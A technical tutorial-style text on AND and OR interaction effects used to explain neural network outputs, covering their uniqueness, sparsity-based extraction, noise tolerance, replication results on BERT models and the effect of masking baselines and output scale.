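
| Set | Loss from masking it, minus smaller OR effects | OR effect | AND effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 − 2 | 3 | 2 |
| {2} | 5 − 5 | 0 | 2 |
| {3} | 5 − 2 | 3 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (5 − 0) − 3 − 0 | 2 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | (5 − 2) − 3 − 3 | −3 | 3 |
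| {2, 3} | (5 − 2) − 0 − 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (5 − 0) − 3 − 0 − 3 − 2 + 3 − 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only variable 2 present, the only non-zero effect that counts is the 2 on {1, 2}, which matches v(2) = 2. With only variable 3 present, the effects on {3} and {1, 3} count, and they sum to 3 − 3 = 0. With variables 1 and 3 present, all four non-zero effects count, and they sum to 3 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 5.

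Both lists reproduce all eight outputs, and both have four non-zero terms. But someone who read only the AND list would conclude that variable 2 has an effect of its own and variable 3 has none. That is correct when starting from an empty input, where adding variable 2 raises the output by 2 and adding variable 3 doesn't change it. Someone who read only the OR list would conclude the opposite, which is correct when starting from the full input, where removing variable 2 doesn't change the output and removing variable 3 lowers it by 3.

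The polynomial for the running example shows the same change of starting point. Let yᵢ = 1 − zᵢ, so that yᵢ is 1 when variable i is masked. Substituting 1 − yᵢ for zᵢ in 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₁z₂ + 3z₁z₃ gives

5 − 3y₁ − 3y₃ − 2y₁y₂ + 3y₁y₃.

The constant is now the output on the full input, and the other coefficients are the OR effects with their signs reversed.

### Interaction with everyone else present

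The OR interaction has a close relative in game theory. Grabisch and colleagues define the *co-Möbius* coefficient of S as

b(S) = Σ (−1)^|L| v(N\L) over all L ⊆ S.

This is the marginal interaction of S when all the variables outside S are present. Comparing the signs with those in Li and Zhang's formula gives

I_or(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1) b(S).

The two numbers are equal for sets with an odd number of variables and have opposite signs for sets with an even number. In the running example, b is −2 for {1, 2} and 3 for {1, 3}. (The software paper *shapiq* (2024) links the co-Möbius coefficients to the dividends of a "conjugate game" that it defines as v(N\T), without subtracting from v(N). That version reverses the sign of every non-empty set's dividend.)

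Grabisch and colleagues show that b(S) is also the sum of the AND effects of S and every larger set that contains it. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices include only a fraction of each larger set's effect, whereas the co-Möbius coefficient includes all of it. For variable 1 in the running example, the sum is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the dividend the *internal interaction index* and the co-Möbius coefficient the *external interaction index*. Their external axiom requires the index of S to stay the same in the smaller game where only the members of S play and everyone outside S is always present. In that game, a coalition L ⊆ S is worth v(L ∪ (N\S)) − v(N\S). If this axiom replaces the internal one in Theorem 4.9, the external index is the only one that satisfies all the axioms (Theorem 4.10).

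The other axioms make the index a weighted average of marginal interactions, so we only need to find the weights. In the unanimity game for N, the index of S equals the weight of the full context. If all the outsiders are permanently present, the game becomes the unanimity game for S, in which S has an index of 1. The external axiom requires these two indices to be equal, so the full context has weight 1 and every other context has weight 0.

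The theorem characterises b(S), not the OR interaction. In the unanimity game for {1, 3}, the pair has an external index of 1 but an OR effect of −1. The OR effect therefore violates the dummy partnership axiom, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of synergy. In the running example, the OR effect of {1, 3} is −3 because masking either variable removes the whole joint effect, so the two separate losses count it twice.

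As with AND effects, the sign of a pair's OR effect is ambiguous on its own. "Boring" and "disappointing" also have a negative OR effect, although they are substitutes. The single effects distinguish the two pairs, since each adjective has an OR effect of 0, whereas variables 1 and 3 each have an OR effect of 3.

The AND and OR effects of small sets also depend on very different inputs. For two words in a twenty-word text, the AND effect is computed from four versions of the text that keep at most those two words, while the OR effect is computed from four versions that remove at most those two.

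### Belief and plausibility

Grabisch and colleagues point out a parallel with evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. In this theory, N is a set of possible answers to a question, one of which is true. A piece of evidence may support a set of answers without favouring any answer inside it, and the *mass* of the set measures this support.

Suppose there are three suspects, Ann, Bob and Carl, and a witness says that the culprit was Ann or Bob. We give the set {Ann, Bob} a mass of 0.6 based on this statement, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the set of all three suspects. The *belief* in a set T is the total mass of the sets that lie inside T. The *plausibility* of T is the total mass of the sets that overlap T. The belief that Ann did it is 0, because no mass is assigned to Ann alone, but the plausibility is 1, because both sets include her. For Carl, the belief is 0 and the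 plausibility is 0.4.

The masses are both the AND effects of the belief function and the OR effects of its dual, the plausibility function. The co-Möbius coefficients of belief are called the *commonality function* in this theory. Unlike a network's effects, which are often negative, masses are always zero or positive.

### What it costs to convert one trigger into the other

An OR trigger is 0 only if every variable in its set is absent. In the 0/1 variables zᵢ, it equals 1 minus the product of (1 − zᵢ) over all i in S. For two variables, this is

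1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂.

Multiplying out the brackets for a larger set gives the inclusion–exclusion formula:

t_or(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|L|+1) t_and(L, T) over all non-empty L ⊆ S.

A single OR effect over m variables therefore becomes 2^m − 1 AND effects, one for each non-empty subset. That is 3 effects for two variables, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Suppose a review contains five negative adjectives, any one of which lowers the score by 2, and the others lower it no further. An AND-only explanation assigns −2 to each adjective, +2 to each pair, −2 to each trio, and so on. All 31 effects have the same magnitude, so a researcher cannot shorten the list by dropping the small ones.

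The formula also holds with AND and OR exchanged, so converting a single effect produces the same number of terms in either direction. A five-word phrase that means something only as a whole can be written as one AND effect or as 31 OR effects. Which form is shorter depends on the model and the input, and when several effects occur together, some of the converted terms may cancel.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, use only OR effects. They study networks that generate pictures and ask which parts of an inner layer's activity produce which regions. The variables are patches of the picture, and T is the set of patches that the network must generate correctly. In place of v(T), they use the smallest departure from the layer's average activity that still reproduces the patches in T. This is a list of numbers, and the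 OR formula applies to each entry separately. If some of the activity draws a shape that spans three patches, the network needs that activity whenever T includes at least one of the three. Expressing this takes one OR effect, but would take seven AND effects.

They applied the method to four image generators, with nine patches per picture, and found that most of the OR effects were close to zero. The sum of the triggered effects differed from the actual activity by about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The formula guarantees that the two match, as it does for AND effects, so the close fit is not evidence about the networks, and the small difference must come from the computation. The near-zero effects are informative because the formula does not guarantee them.

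### Two complete descriptions of the same outputs

If we know all the OR effects and the constant, we can calculate every output, and from the outputs every AND effect. The direct conversion is the same in both directions:

- I_or(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1) Σ I_and(T) over all T ⊇ S
- I_and(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1) Σ I_or(T) over all T ⊇ S

An OR-only explanation therefore contains no information that the AND-only explanation lacks. Dividing each OR effect equally among the variables in its set gives the same Shapley values as dividing the AND effects. For variable 1, the OR shares sum to 3 + 2/2 − 3/2 = 2.5. The argument from random arrival orders still works, except that an OR effect enters the output when the first variable in its set arrives instead of the last.

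The mathematics of the OR form was also published before it was used on neural networks. Grabisch (2016), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, lists a basis of "conjugate unanimity games", each of which equals 1 on every coalition that shares a member with a given set. These games are the OR triggers, and their coefficients are the same as Li and Zhang's OR interactions, published seven years later. He also states the general principle, from his 2014 work with Ulrich Faigle, that each set function has exactly one set of coefficients in any given basis.

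Other triggers can therefore reproduce the outputs too. Grabisch includes a basis by Yokote and colleagues in which an effect counts when *exactly one* member of its set is present. In the running example, the effects are then 2.5, 1 and 1.5 on the single variables 1, 2 and 3, 1 on {1, 2} and −1.5 on {1, 3}. When variables 1 and 3 are present, the effect on {1, 3} does not count, and the effects that do count add up to 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5. This is the only list of effects that reproduces all eight outputs with this trigger, and its effects on single variables are the Shapley values.

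A different trigger can shorten the list of terms. In the running example, the exactly-one form needs five terms, and the AND and OR forms need four each. The recipe that generated the outputs has only two, because it uses both an AND effect and an OR effect.

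## Is the answer still unique when AND and OR effects are combined?

The answer is no longer unique. The combined model has an AND effect and an OR effect for every subset of N, which makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ unknowns, but the matching property still gives only 2ⁿ equations, one for each masked input. With ten variables, there are 2,048 unknowns and 1,024 equations. If an exact decomposition exists, there are therefore infinitely many.

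Exact decompositions do exist, because the outputs can be divided between the two kinds of effect in any way at all. Take any set function v_and, and let v_or be whatever remains:

v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), for every T ⊆ N.

Applying the AND formula to v_and gives effects that reproduce v_and exactly, and applying the OR formula to v_or does the same for v_or. Together, the two sets of effects match v on every masked input. In the running example, where v(∅) = 0, setting v_or to 0 gives the AND-only list, and setting v_and to 0 gives the OR-only list.

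Once the split of the model's output into v_and and v_or is fixed, the AND and OR effects are unique, because each formula gives the only solution for its part. Every exact decomposition also comes from such a split, since its AND effects add up to some function v_and and its OR effects to some function v_or. Choosing a decomposition therefore amounts to choosing a split.

*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a function of five variables, each 0 or 1. The function adds 1 for each of these conditions that holds: variables 1, 2 and 3 are present; 2 and 3 are present; 3 and 4 are present; at least one of 4 and 5 is present. One split gives three AND effects and one OR effect. If v_and takes the whole output instead, the OR effect becomes AND effects of 1 on {4}, 1 on {5} and −1 on {4, 5}, for a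 total of six AND effects.

The empty set appears in both lists, but only the sum of its two entries matters, and that sum must be v(∅).

### What the papers claim

Li and Zhang claim uniqueness for AND effects alone and for OR effects alone. For the mixture, they write only of seeking "the best combination". Chen and colleagues state more explicitly that the match holds however one divides the output, so it is "still not the ultimate guarantee for the faithfulness" of the effects. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, state their matching theorem for a learned split, and Qin and colleagues make v_and + v_or = v a condition of their own theorem. Zhang and colleagues say that "a specific set of interaction effects" can approximate the network's outputs, which is a claim that such a set exists.

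In their 2024 paper on how networks learn interactions, Ren and colleagues use the combined model but make a stronger claim than the mathematics allows. They write that a non-zero AND effect means the network "must equivalently encode an AND relationship" among the variables. In the running example, however, {1, 2} has an AND effect of −2 under one exact decomposition and 0 under another decomposition of the same model. A non-zero effect shows that the network encodes such a relationship only relative to a split, so the argument depends on how the researcher chose the split.

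### How researchers choose a split

Li and Zhang write the two parts as

- v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + p(T)
- v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − p(T)

with one adjustable number p(T) for each masked input. (Later papers call it γ.) This form excludes nothing, because any split can be written this way by setting p(T) to v_and(T) − v(T)/2. They then look for the values of p that minimise the sum of the absolute effects:

Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)| over all S ⊆ N.

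Chen and colleagues describe the procedure for the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine", which they treat as six variables:

1. Run the model on all 64 masked versions of the sentence and record the log odds of the correct label.
2. Give each of the 64 values of p a starting value.
3. Calculate v_and and v_or, and from them all the AND and OR effects.
4. Add up the absolute effects.
5. Change the values of p slightly in the direction that lowers this total, and repeat from step 3 until it settles.
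6. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

The model runs only in the first step, because p changes how the outputs are split between AND and OR effects without changing the outputs. Extracting effects from a pair of BERT language models took Chen and colleagues about 45 seconds per sentence on average.

The aim is to have few non-zero effects, but their count changes only in whole-number jumps, so it gives a gradual search no direction. The sum of the effects' absolute values changes gradually, and minimising it tends to set many effects to exactly zero. Statisticians use the same technique in the LASSO. Chen and colleagues justify this approach by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. That preference is reasonable, but the matching property doesn't imply that networks are simple in this sense.

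Each effect is a linear function of the values of p, so the sum of the absolute effects is a *convex* function, shaped like a bowl. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the true one, and the standard technique of linear programming can find the minimum exactly. But the bottom of the bowl may be flat, in which case many splits have the same smallest total.

### The running example has one best answer

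If every p starts at 0, the AND part and the OR part each get half of every output. Each effect is then half its value in the corresponding AND-only or OR-only list.

| Decomposition of the running example | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|
| AND effects only: 2, 2, −2, 3 | 9 |
| OR effects only: 3, 3, 2, −3 | 11 |
| Half of each (p = 0) | 10 |
| OR effect of 2 on {1, 2}, AND effect of 3 on {1, 3} | 5 |

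The last row is the recipe that generated the outputs. The corresponding split is as follows.

| Variables kept | v | p | v_and | v_or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

In any exact decomposition, the absolute values of the effects add up to at least 5. Adding variable 1 to variable 3 raises the output from v(3) = 0 to v(13) = 5. Each effect can contribute at most its absolute value to this increase, because its trigger is either 0 or 1.

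The recipe is also the only decomposition that reaches this minimum. If the total is exactly 5, every non-zero effect has to contribute its full absolute value to the rise. It must be positive, and it must start to count when variable 1 joins variable 3. Only four effects do so: the AND and OR effects of {1}, the AND effect of {1, 3} and the OR effect of {1, 2}. All others are zero. Three outputs then determine these four:

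- With only variable 2 present, only the OR effect of {1, 2} counts, so it equals v(2) = 2.
- With only variable 1 present, the two effects of {1} count as well. Since v(1) is also 2, they add up to 0, and because neither can be negative, both are 0.
- With variables 1 and 3 present, the output is 5, which leaves 3 for the AND effect of {1, 3}.

In this case, then, minimising the total recovers the recipe from the outputs alone.

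The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the sum of absolute effects for any model. All effects of non-empty sets contribute to the output on the full input, and none contribute on the fully masked input. These effects therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), and their absolute values add up to at least |v(N) − v(∅)|. Any exact decomposition in which none of these effects is negative reaches this limit, so two such decompositions of the same model have the same sum of absolute effects.

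### When the smallest total does not decide

The simplest tie involves one variable. Its AND and OR triggers are identical, so an effect of 1 can go into either list or be split between them. This is mostly harmless, because a researcher can add the two entries together. But if the effect is split in half, both entries may fall below the threshold, and Li and Zhang's note gives no rule for splitting it.

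Ties between pairs are more serious. Suppose that two words each add 1 to a model's score, whatever else is present. The model is x₁ + x₂, where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked, and most people would say that the words do not interact. But an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 on the pair give the same outputs:

| Words kept | Two separate effects | AND effect plus OR effect |
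|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Both versions have two terms and a total of 2. One has no interaction, and the other has a synergy and a redundancy that cancel. Mixtures of the two versions also have a total of 2, so we cannot use sparsity to distinguish no interaction from two interactions of equal size.

This is not a rare coincidence. For any model with two variables and v(∅) = 0, let o be the OR effect of the pair. The matching property then determines the rest:

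- variable 1 has an effect of v(1) − o
- variable 2 has an effect of v(2) − o
- the pair has an AND effect of v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + o

The total is the sum of the distances from o to four numbers: 0, v(1), v(2) and v(1) + v(2) − v(12). With these in increasing order, any o between the second and third minimizes the total, so the answer is unique only if those two numbers are equal. In the running example with variable 3 masked, the four numbers are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so o must be 2. In most two-variable models the middle numbers differ, so a range of values of o give the same minimum total.

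Take a model with v(1) = 1, v(2) = 3 and v(12) = 5. The four numbers in order are −1, 0, 1 and 3, so o can be anything from 0 to 1. The two ends of the range look like this:

| Variable 1 | Variable 2 | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Each row has three non-zero effects, so we can't choose between the rows by counting terms either. They differ in whether variable 1 has an effect of its own, whether the variables are partly redundant, and how strong their synergy is.

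With more variables, the same exchange works for any pair. If a best decomposition gives variables 1 and 2 positive effects of their own, we can subtract a small amount t from each and add t to both the AND effect and the OR effect of {1, 2}. The outputs stay the same because x₁ + x₂ equals the AND trigger plus the OR trigger. The total loses 2t from the single effects and gains at most 2t from the pair. Since the total was already minimal, it cannot fall, so the new decomposition is equally good. The argument also works for two negative effects.

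So a best decomposition is never unique if three or more variables have non-zero effects of their own in it, because at least two of those effects must have the same sign. The running example avoids this only because none of its variables has an effect of its own. That is unlikely to be true of trained models, since single words and image patches often affect the output by themselves.

Li and Zhang's usual starting point, p = 0, works as an informal tie-break. For x₁ + x₂, it gives each part half of the outputs, with no effect on the pair and a total that is already at its minimum of 2. A search that always starts from the same place and follows the same steps gives repeatable answers, but which of the tied answers it returns depends on the starting point and step size, not on the model. Linear programming could find the largest and smallest value that each effect takes among the best decompositions.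 An effect whose whole range is positive would be much safer to interpret.

### Noise and the small error tolerance

Li and Zhang also allow the explanation to differ slightly from the model's outputs, which can make it much shorter because high-order effects amplify small irregularities in those outputs. An AND effect of order s adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the effect has a noise variance of 2ˢσ², because variances add whether the outputs are added or subtracted. Chen and colleagues prove this and note that it also holds for OR effects.

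| Order of the effect | Outputs in the sum | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 4 | 2σ |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32σ |

A network usually returns the same output for the same input, so "noise" here means small irregularities that follow no useful pattern. AND effects alone can reproduce any list of outputs, including noise, so Chen and colleagues are, strictly speaking, wrong to say that AND and OR effects cannot model it. But doing so takes many large effects. If the outputs of a ten-variable model were pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the absolute values of the AND effects would add up to about 54 on average, even though every output would probably be within 0.05 of zero.

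To keep such irregularities out of the explanation, Li and Zhang add a correction ε(T) to each output before splitting it:

- v_and(T) = (v(T) + ε(T))/2 + p(T)
- v_or(T) = (v(T) + ε(T))/2 − p(T)

The search adjusts ε and p together, but no correction may exceed a fixed tolerance. Zhang and colleagues express the same idea as a constraint: on every masked input, the triggered effects must add up to within the tolerance of the network's output. (Cheng and colleagues subtract the correction, and print +p in both parts, in which case the parts would no longer add up to the corrected output. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) has the right signs.)

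The size of the tolerance varies between papers. Li and Zhang suggest 5 per cent of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. Cheng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, use 2 per cent of the average of this difference over many inputs. Every input then has the same absolute tolerance, which can be large relative to an input's own difference. For example, if the average difference is 5, the tolerance is 0.1. For an input with a difference of only 0.5, that tolerance is 20 per cent of the difference.

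With a tolerance, even the running example no longer has a unique answer. Five per cent of 5 is 0.25, so the output on the full input may be as low as 4.75. If the fully masked output stays at 0, the smallest possible total is also 4.75. An OR effect of 2 on {1, 2} and an AND effect of 2.75 on {1, 3} reach this total, as do effects of 1.75 and 3, and of 2.25 and 2.5. All three answers contain the same two interactions with different sizes.

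The tolerance allows larger changes in the effects of larger groups. Raising or lowering each output by the tolerance, following the signs in the definition of an AND effect, can change an effect of order s by up to 2ˢ times the tolerance. At order 6, with a tolerance of 2 per cent of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs, the change can reach 128 per cent of that difference. Two lists of effects can therefore fit every output within this tolerance and still give very different values for the same group of six variables.

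The treatment of the constant also begins to matter here. If the total includes the empty set, the search can lower the total by shifting the fully masked output towards zero. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* avoids this by leaving the empty set out.

### Do repeated searches agree?

Chen and colleagues tested this on two sizes of BERT they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they ran the search twice from different random starting values of p. They then compared the 100 largest AND effects between the two runs, and did the same for the 100 largest OR effects.

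| Model | Shared AND effects | Shared OR effects |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Even these low figures include some overlap that would occur by chance. Chen and colleagues generally used eight to ten variables per input. Ten variables give 1,023 non-empty sets, so two lists of 100 sets drawn at random would have about 10 in common. With fewer variables, the chance overlap would be higher. Ambiguity about single variables cannot explain much of the disagreement, because at most ten of the 100 sets in each list contain only one variable.

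Chen and colleagues explain the result as two local minima with similar totals. But in a convex problem, every local minimum is a global one. If the two totals are equal, every mixture of the two answers has the same total. If the totals differ, at least one search stopped before reaching the minimum.

The search may have stopped early because its starting values were random. Chen and colleagues drew each starting p from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By the same arithmetic as for noise, this gives an order-ten effect a random starting component with a standard deviation of 32. Unless the search removes almost all of this component, the remainder will dominate the list of largest effects. The test therefore shows that random starts are unreliable with this procedure, but not how much of the disagreement comes from true ties. Comparing the runs with an exact linear-programming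 solution would separate the effect of true ties from that of early stops.

Unstable extraction also complicates comparisons between prompts. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In the cases they plotted, 60 to 80 per cent of the large effects changed sign or changed size by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. They attribute this to the language models. The new prompt does change the outputs on the masked inputs, but some of the changes in the effects could come from the search choosing a different split. Extracting the effects twice from the same prompt, with different starting values, would show how much the search contributes.

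### Looking for effects that several models share

Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone is not enough. When several models have learned the same task, they also prefer effects that appear in all of them, which they argue are more believable than effects that appear in only one. Their method therefore chooses the splits for all the models together.

For each set S, it takes the largest absolute AND effect among the models, and likewise the largest absolute OR effect. The quantity to minimise is

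Σ max |I_and(S)| + Σ max |I_or(S)| + α · (sum of all absolute effects in all models),

where each maximum is over the models and α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that one model has an effect of 3 on some set. A second model can then have an effect of up to 3 on the same set without increasing the maximum, whereas an effect on a set that the first model does not use costs the full amount. The search therefore favours splits in which the models use the same sets.

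Without the last term, the models could have many redundant effects, because effects that never exceed the maximum would not be penalized. The α term penalizes them slightly. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the models shared fewer effects, while the number of large effects changed little. They also split each model's p into a common part and a model-specific part, and limit the size of the model-specific part because they assume that well-trained models divide into AND and OR effects in similar ways.

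The method was applied to pairs of language models and to one pair of image classifiers. In one sentence with ten variables, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 largest effects, compared with 16 when each model's split was chosen for sparsity alone. Part of this increase is due to the method's design, which rewards the same overlap that the test measures. The result shows that the models' outputs are compatible with more similar explanations, but it doesn't show that the additional shared effects are more accurate.

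In that sentence, two different models shared 32 per cent of their largest effects under the sparsity rule, while runs on a single model in the random-start test shared at most 21 per cent. The comparison is rough because the lists differ in length and the 32 per cent comes from one example, but it suggests that the starting point can matter as much as the choice of model.

Sharing can break ties, but the result depends on which models the researcher compares. Take again the model x₁ + x₂, and call it A. Suppose that model B returns 1 if at least one of the two words is present, and that model C returns 1 if the first word is present and ignores the second. For any α above 0, minimising Chen and colleagues' total, with p otherwise unrestricted, gives A the following effects:

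| A is paired with | Effect of each word in A | AND effect of the pair in A | OR effect of the pair in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B has an OR effect of 1 on the pair, so assigning A the same effect does not increase the maximum. A then needs an AND effect to make up the rest of its output. C has an effect on the first word alone, so separate effects for A's words increase the maximum less than the OR and AND effects would. A's outputs are the same in both cases, but its words interact only when the researcher compares it with B.

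## How much do the effects depend on masking and on the output chosen?

The matching property fixes every AND effect once the 2ⁿ outputs v(S) are known, but those outputs depend on what the researcher substitutes for a masked variable, which of the model's numbers they choose to explain, and what they count as one variable. Two researchers who make different choices can exactly match the outputs of the same model on the same input and still disagree about which variables interact.

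Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (3, 2), where it returns 6.

| Baseline values | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, v(∅) and the three effects add up to 6. With baseline (0, 0), the whole output comes from the interaction, and with (3, 0), it all comes from variable 2 alone. A variable whose baseline value equals its actual value has no effects, because masking it changes nothing. For example, a black patch of a photograph cannot have an effect if black is the baseline.

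### The Taylor expansion at the baseline

Writing each variable as its baseline value plus a difference explains the table:

x₁x₂ = b₁b₂ + b₂(x₁ − b₁) + b₁(x₂ − b₂) + (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

The four terms are the constant, the two single effects and the pair effect. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formulas for a product with any coefficient.

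The formula is a simple case of a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point. Each term is a coefficient times powers of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ. Masking variable i sets xᵢ to bᵢ, so every term containing that difference becomes zero. The output on a masked input is therefore the sum of the terms that involve only unmasked variables. If we group the terms by which variables they contain, the group totals have the matching property, so by uniqueness they are the AND effects. Ren and colleagues prove this in their 2024 paper on how networks learn interactions.

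An AND effect can thus combine terms of different forms. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2) with baseline (1, 1), the pair effect is 8, and the terms 2(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) and (x₁ − 1)²(x₂ − 1) contribute 4 each.

This reading requires the Taylor series to converge to the function, a condition that Fumagalli and colleagues state and Ren and colleagues assume without stating. The condition can fail for the many networks that contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, every derivative of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the series is 0 everywhere. But at (1, 1) the function returns 1, and the pair has an AND effect of 1.

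### Baselines in practice

For images, the simplest baselines are zero (usually black), the average value over the dataset, and a blurred copy of the picture. Ren and colleagues object to all three in their 2023 paper on absence states. Black or grey patches can form new edges, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes.

Masking inside the network avoids painting over parts of the picture. In their 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues set a patch's features to 0 just after an early ReLU layer, where 0 is an ordinary value that means a unit did not respond. For three-dimensional scans, they moved the points of a masked cluster to the cluster's centre. Zhang and colleagues later moved them to the centre of the whole object, which also hides where the cluster was.

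Text models differ in whether they have learned to treat any input as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, which learns that the mask token means "no information at this position". Most large language models are instead trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. For them, according to the same paper, a zero vector or a padding token is an unfamiliar input rather than a sign that information is missing. This argument is based on how the models are trained rather than on a measurement, but it applies to the work of Zhang and colleagues, who replace masked phrases in such models with a baseline embedding and call it a no-information state.

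Tokens can also be masked without a replacement value. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which explains models that take both pictures and text, changes the attention mask, the list of positions that the model may read. Setting a token's entry to zero hides that token from the rest of the input. The model still gives an output for every subset of tokens, so the AND effects are still unique, but there is no baseline point at which to take a Taylor expansion.

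### Learning the baseline

Ren and colleagues (2023) propose choosing baselines by the explanations they produce. They start with functions that have an obvious neutral point, such as w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), which is 0 whenever x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 3. At the input (3, 4), the baseline (2, 3) gives only one effect, w for the pair. The baseline (1, 1) gives a constant of 2w, individual effects of −4w for x₁ and −3w for x₂, and a pair effect of 6w. The Shapley values change from w/2 each to −w for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For such a product, m wrong baseline values can turn one effect into as many as 2^m.

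The extra effects belong to smaller sets, so Ren and colleagues look for baseline values that minimise the low-order effects across a dataset. Calculating all of these effects takes too much compute for images, so they instead penalise the change in output when one variable is added to a small set of others, since that change contains only low-order effects. They start from zero or average values and adjust them by gradient descent.

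They tested the method on 100 generated formulas with binary variables and known neutral values. About 98 per cent of the learned values were closer to the correct neutral value than to the incorrect one. On a set of published functions, 87 to 92 per cent were, depending on the starting values and the penalty.

No correct answer is known for real images, so Ren and colleagues masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs, and added up the absolute values of the AND effects that remained or newly appeared. They subtracted the total for white noise, then divided by the total for the original image. A good baseline should give a low ratio.

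| Baseline | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values plausible given the unmasked parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The zero baseline is much worse than the average baseline for digits and somewhat better for photographs, so neither is a safe default. The learned baseline has the lowest ratio in both columns, but it was trained with a penalty on much the same quantity that the ratio measures.

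### Does a short explanation show that the baseline is right?

Ren and colleagues define the true absence of a variable as the state that triggers the fewest patterns, and appeal to Occam's razor. This makes part of the argument circular, because researchers who choose the baseline that gives the fewest large effects cannot cite the small number of effects as a discovery about the network. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper on sparse concepts that sparsity depends on both the baseline and the network.

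We also can't choose a sensible baseline by brevity alone. For a single input, using the input itself as the baseline always gives the shortest explanation, because only a constant remains. In the table for x₁x₂, the baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) each leave one effect of 6, but on different sets. To exclude degenerate answers, we need another constraint. The sparse-concepts paper keeps each baseline value within a tenth of a standard deviation of the variable's average. In a test on 20 inputs to one network, values learned within this range still gave fewer strong effects than the averages did.

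Using the same baseline for many inputs also prevents the trivial answer, but the baseline chosen may not represent absence. In a linear model, the effect of variable i is βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is its baseline value. The sum of the absolute effects over a dataset is smallest when bᵢ is the median of xᵢ. Searching for small effects would therefore make the median count as "absent", even for a variable such as a debt or a dose, where zero clearly means absence.

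One of Ren and colleagues' examples contains the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94), with both variables equal to 1. They regard 0.94 as the correct baseline for x₄ because the term is zero there, which gives x₆ a Shapley value of −0.06. With zero baselines its value is +0.87, which they consider wrong because the coefficient is negative. But if both variables really can be 0, +0.87 is a correct measure of something different, the average effect of raising x₆ from 0 to 1. This raises the output by 1.86 when x₄ is 0 and lowers it by 0.12 when x₄ is 1.

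The learned baseline is still a legitimate choice, since every baseline gives an exact match. It is useful for finding how simply AND effects can describe the model. But a doctor who wants to know how much raised blood pressure adds to a predicted risk needs normal blood pressure as the baseline, even if the explanation is longer.

### The scale of the output

Suppose that two words each add 2 to the log odds of a class, starting from 0. On this scale the words do not interact. The same model gives different answers if the researcher explains another number:

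| Output explained | Neither word | One word | Both words | AND effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
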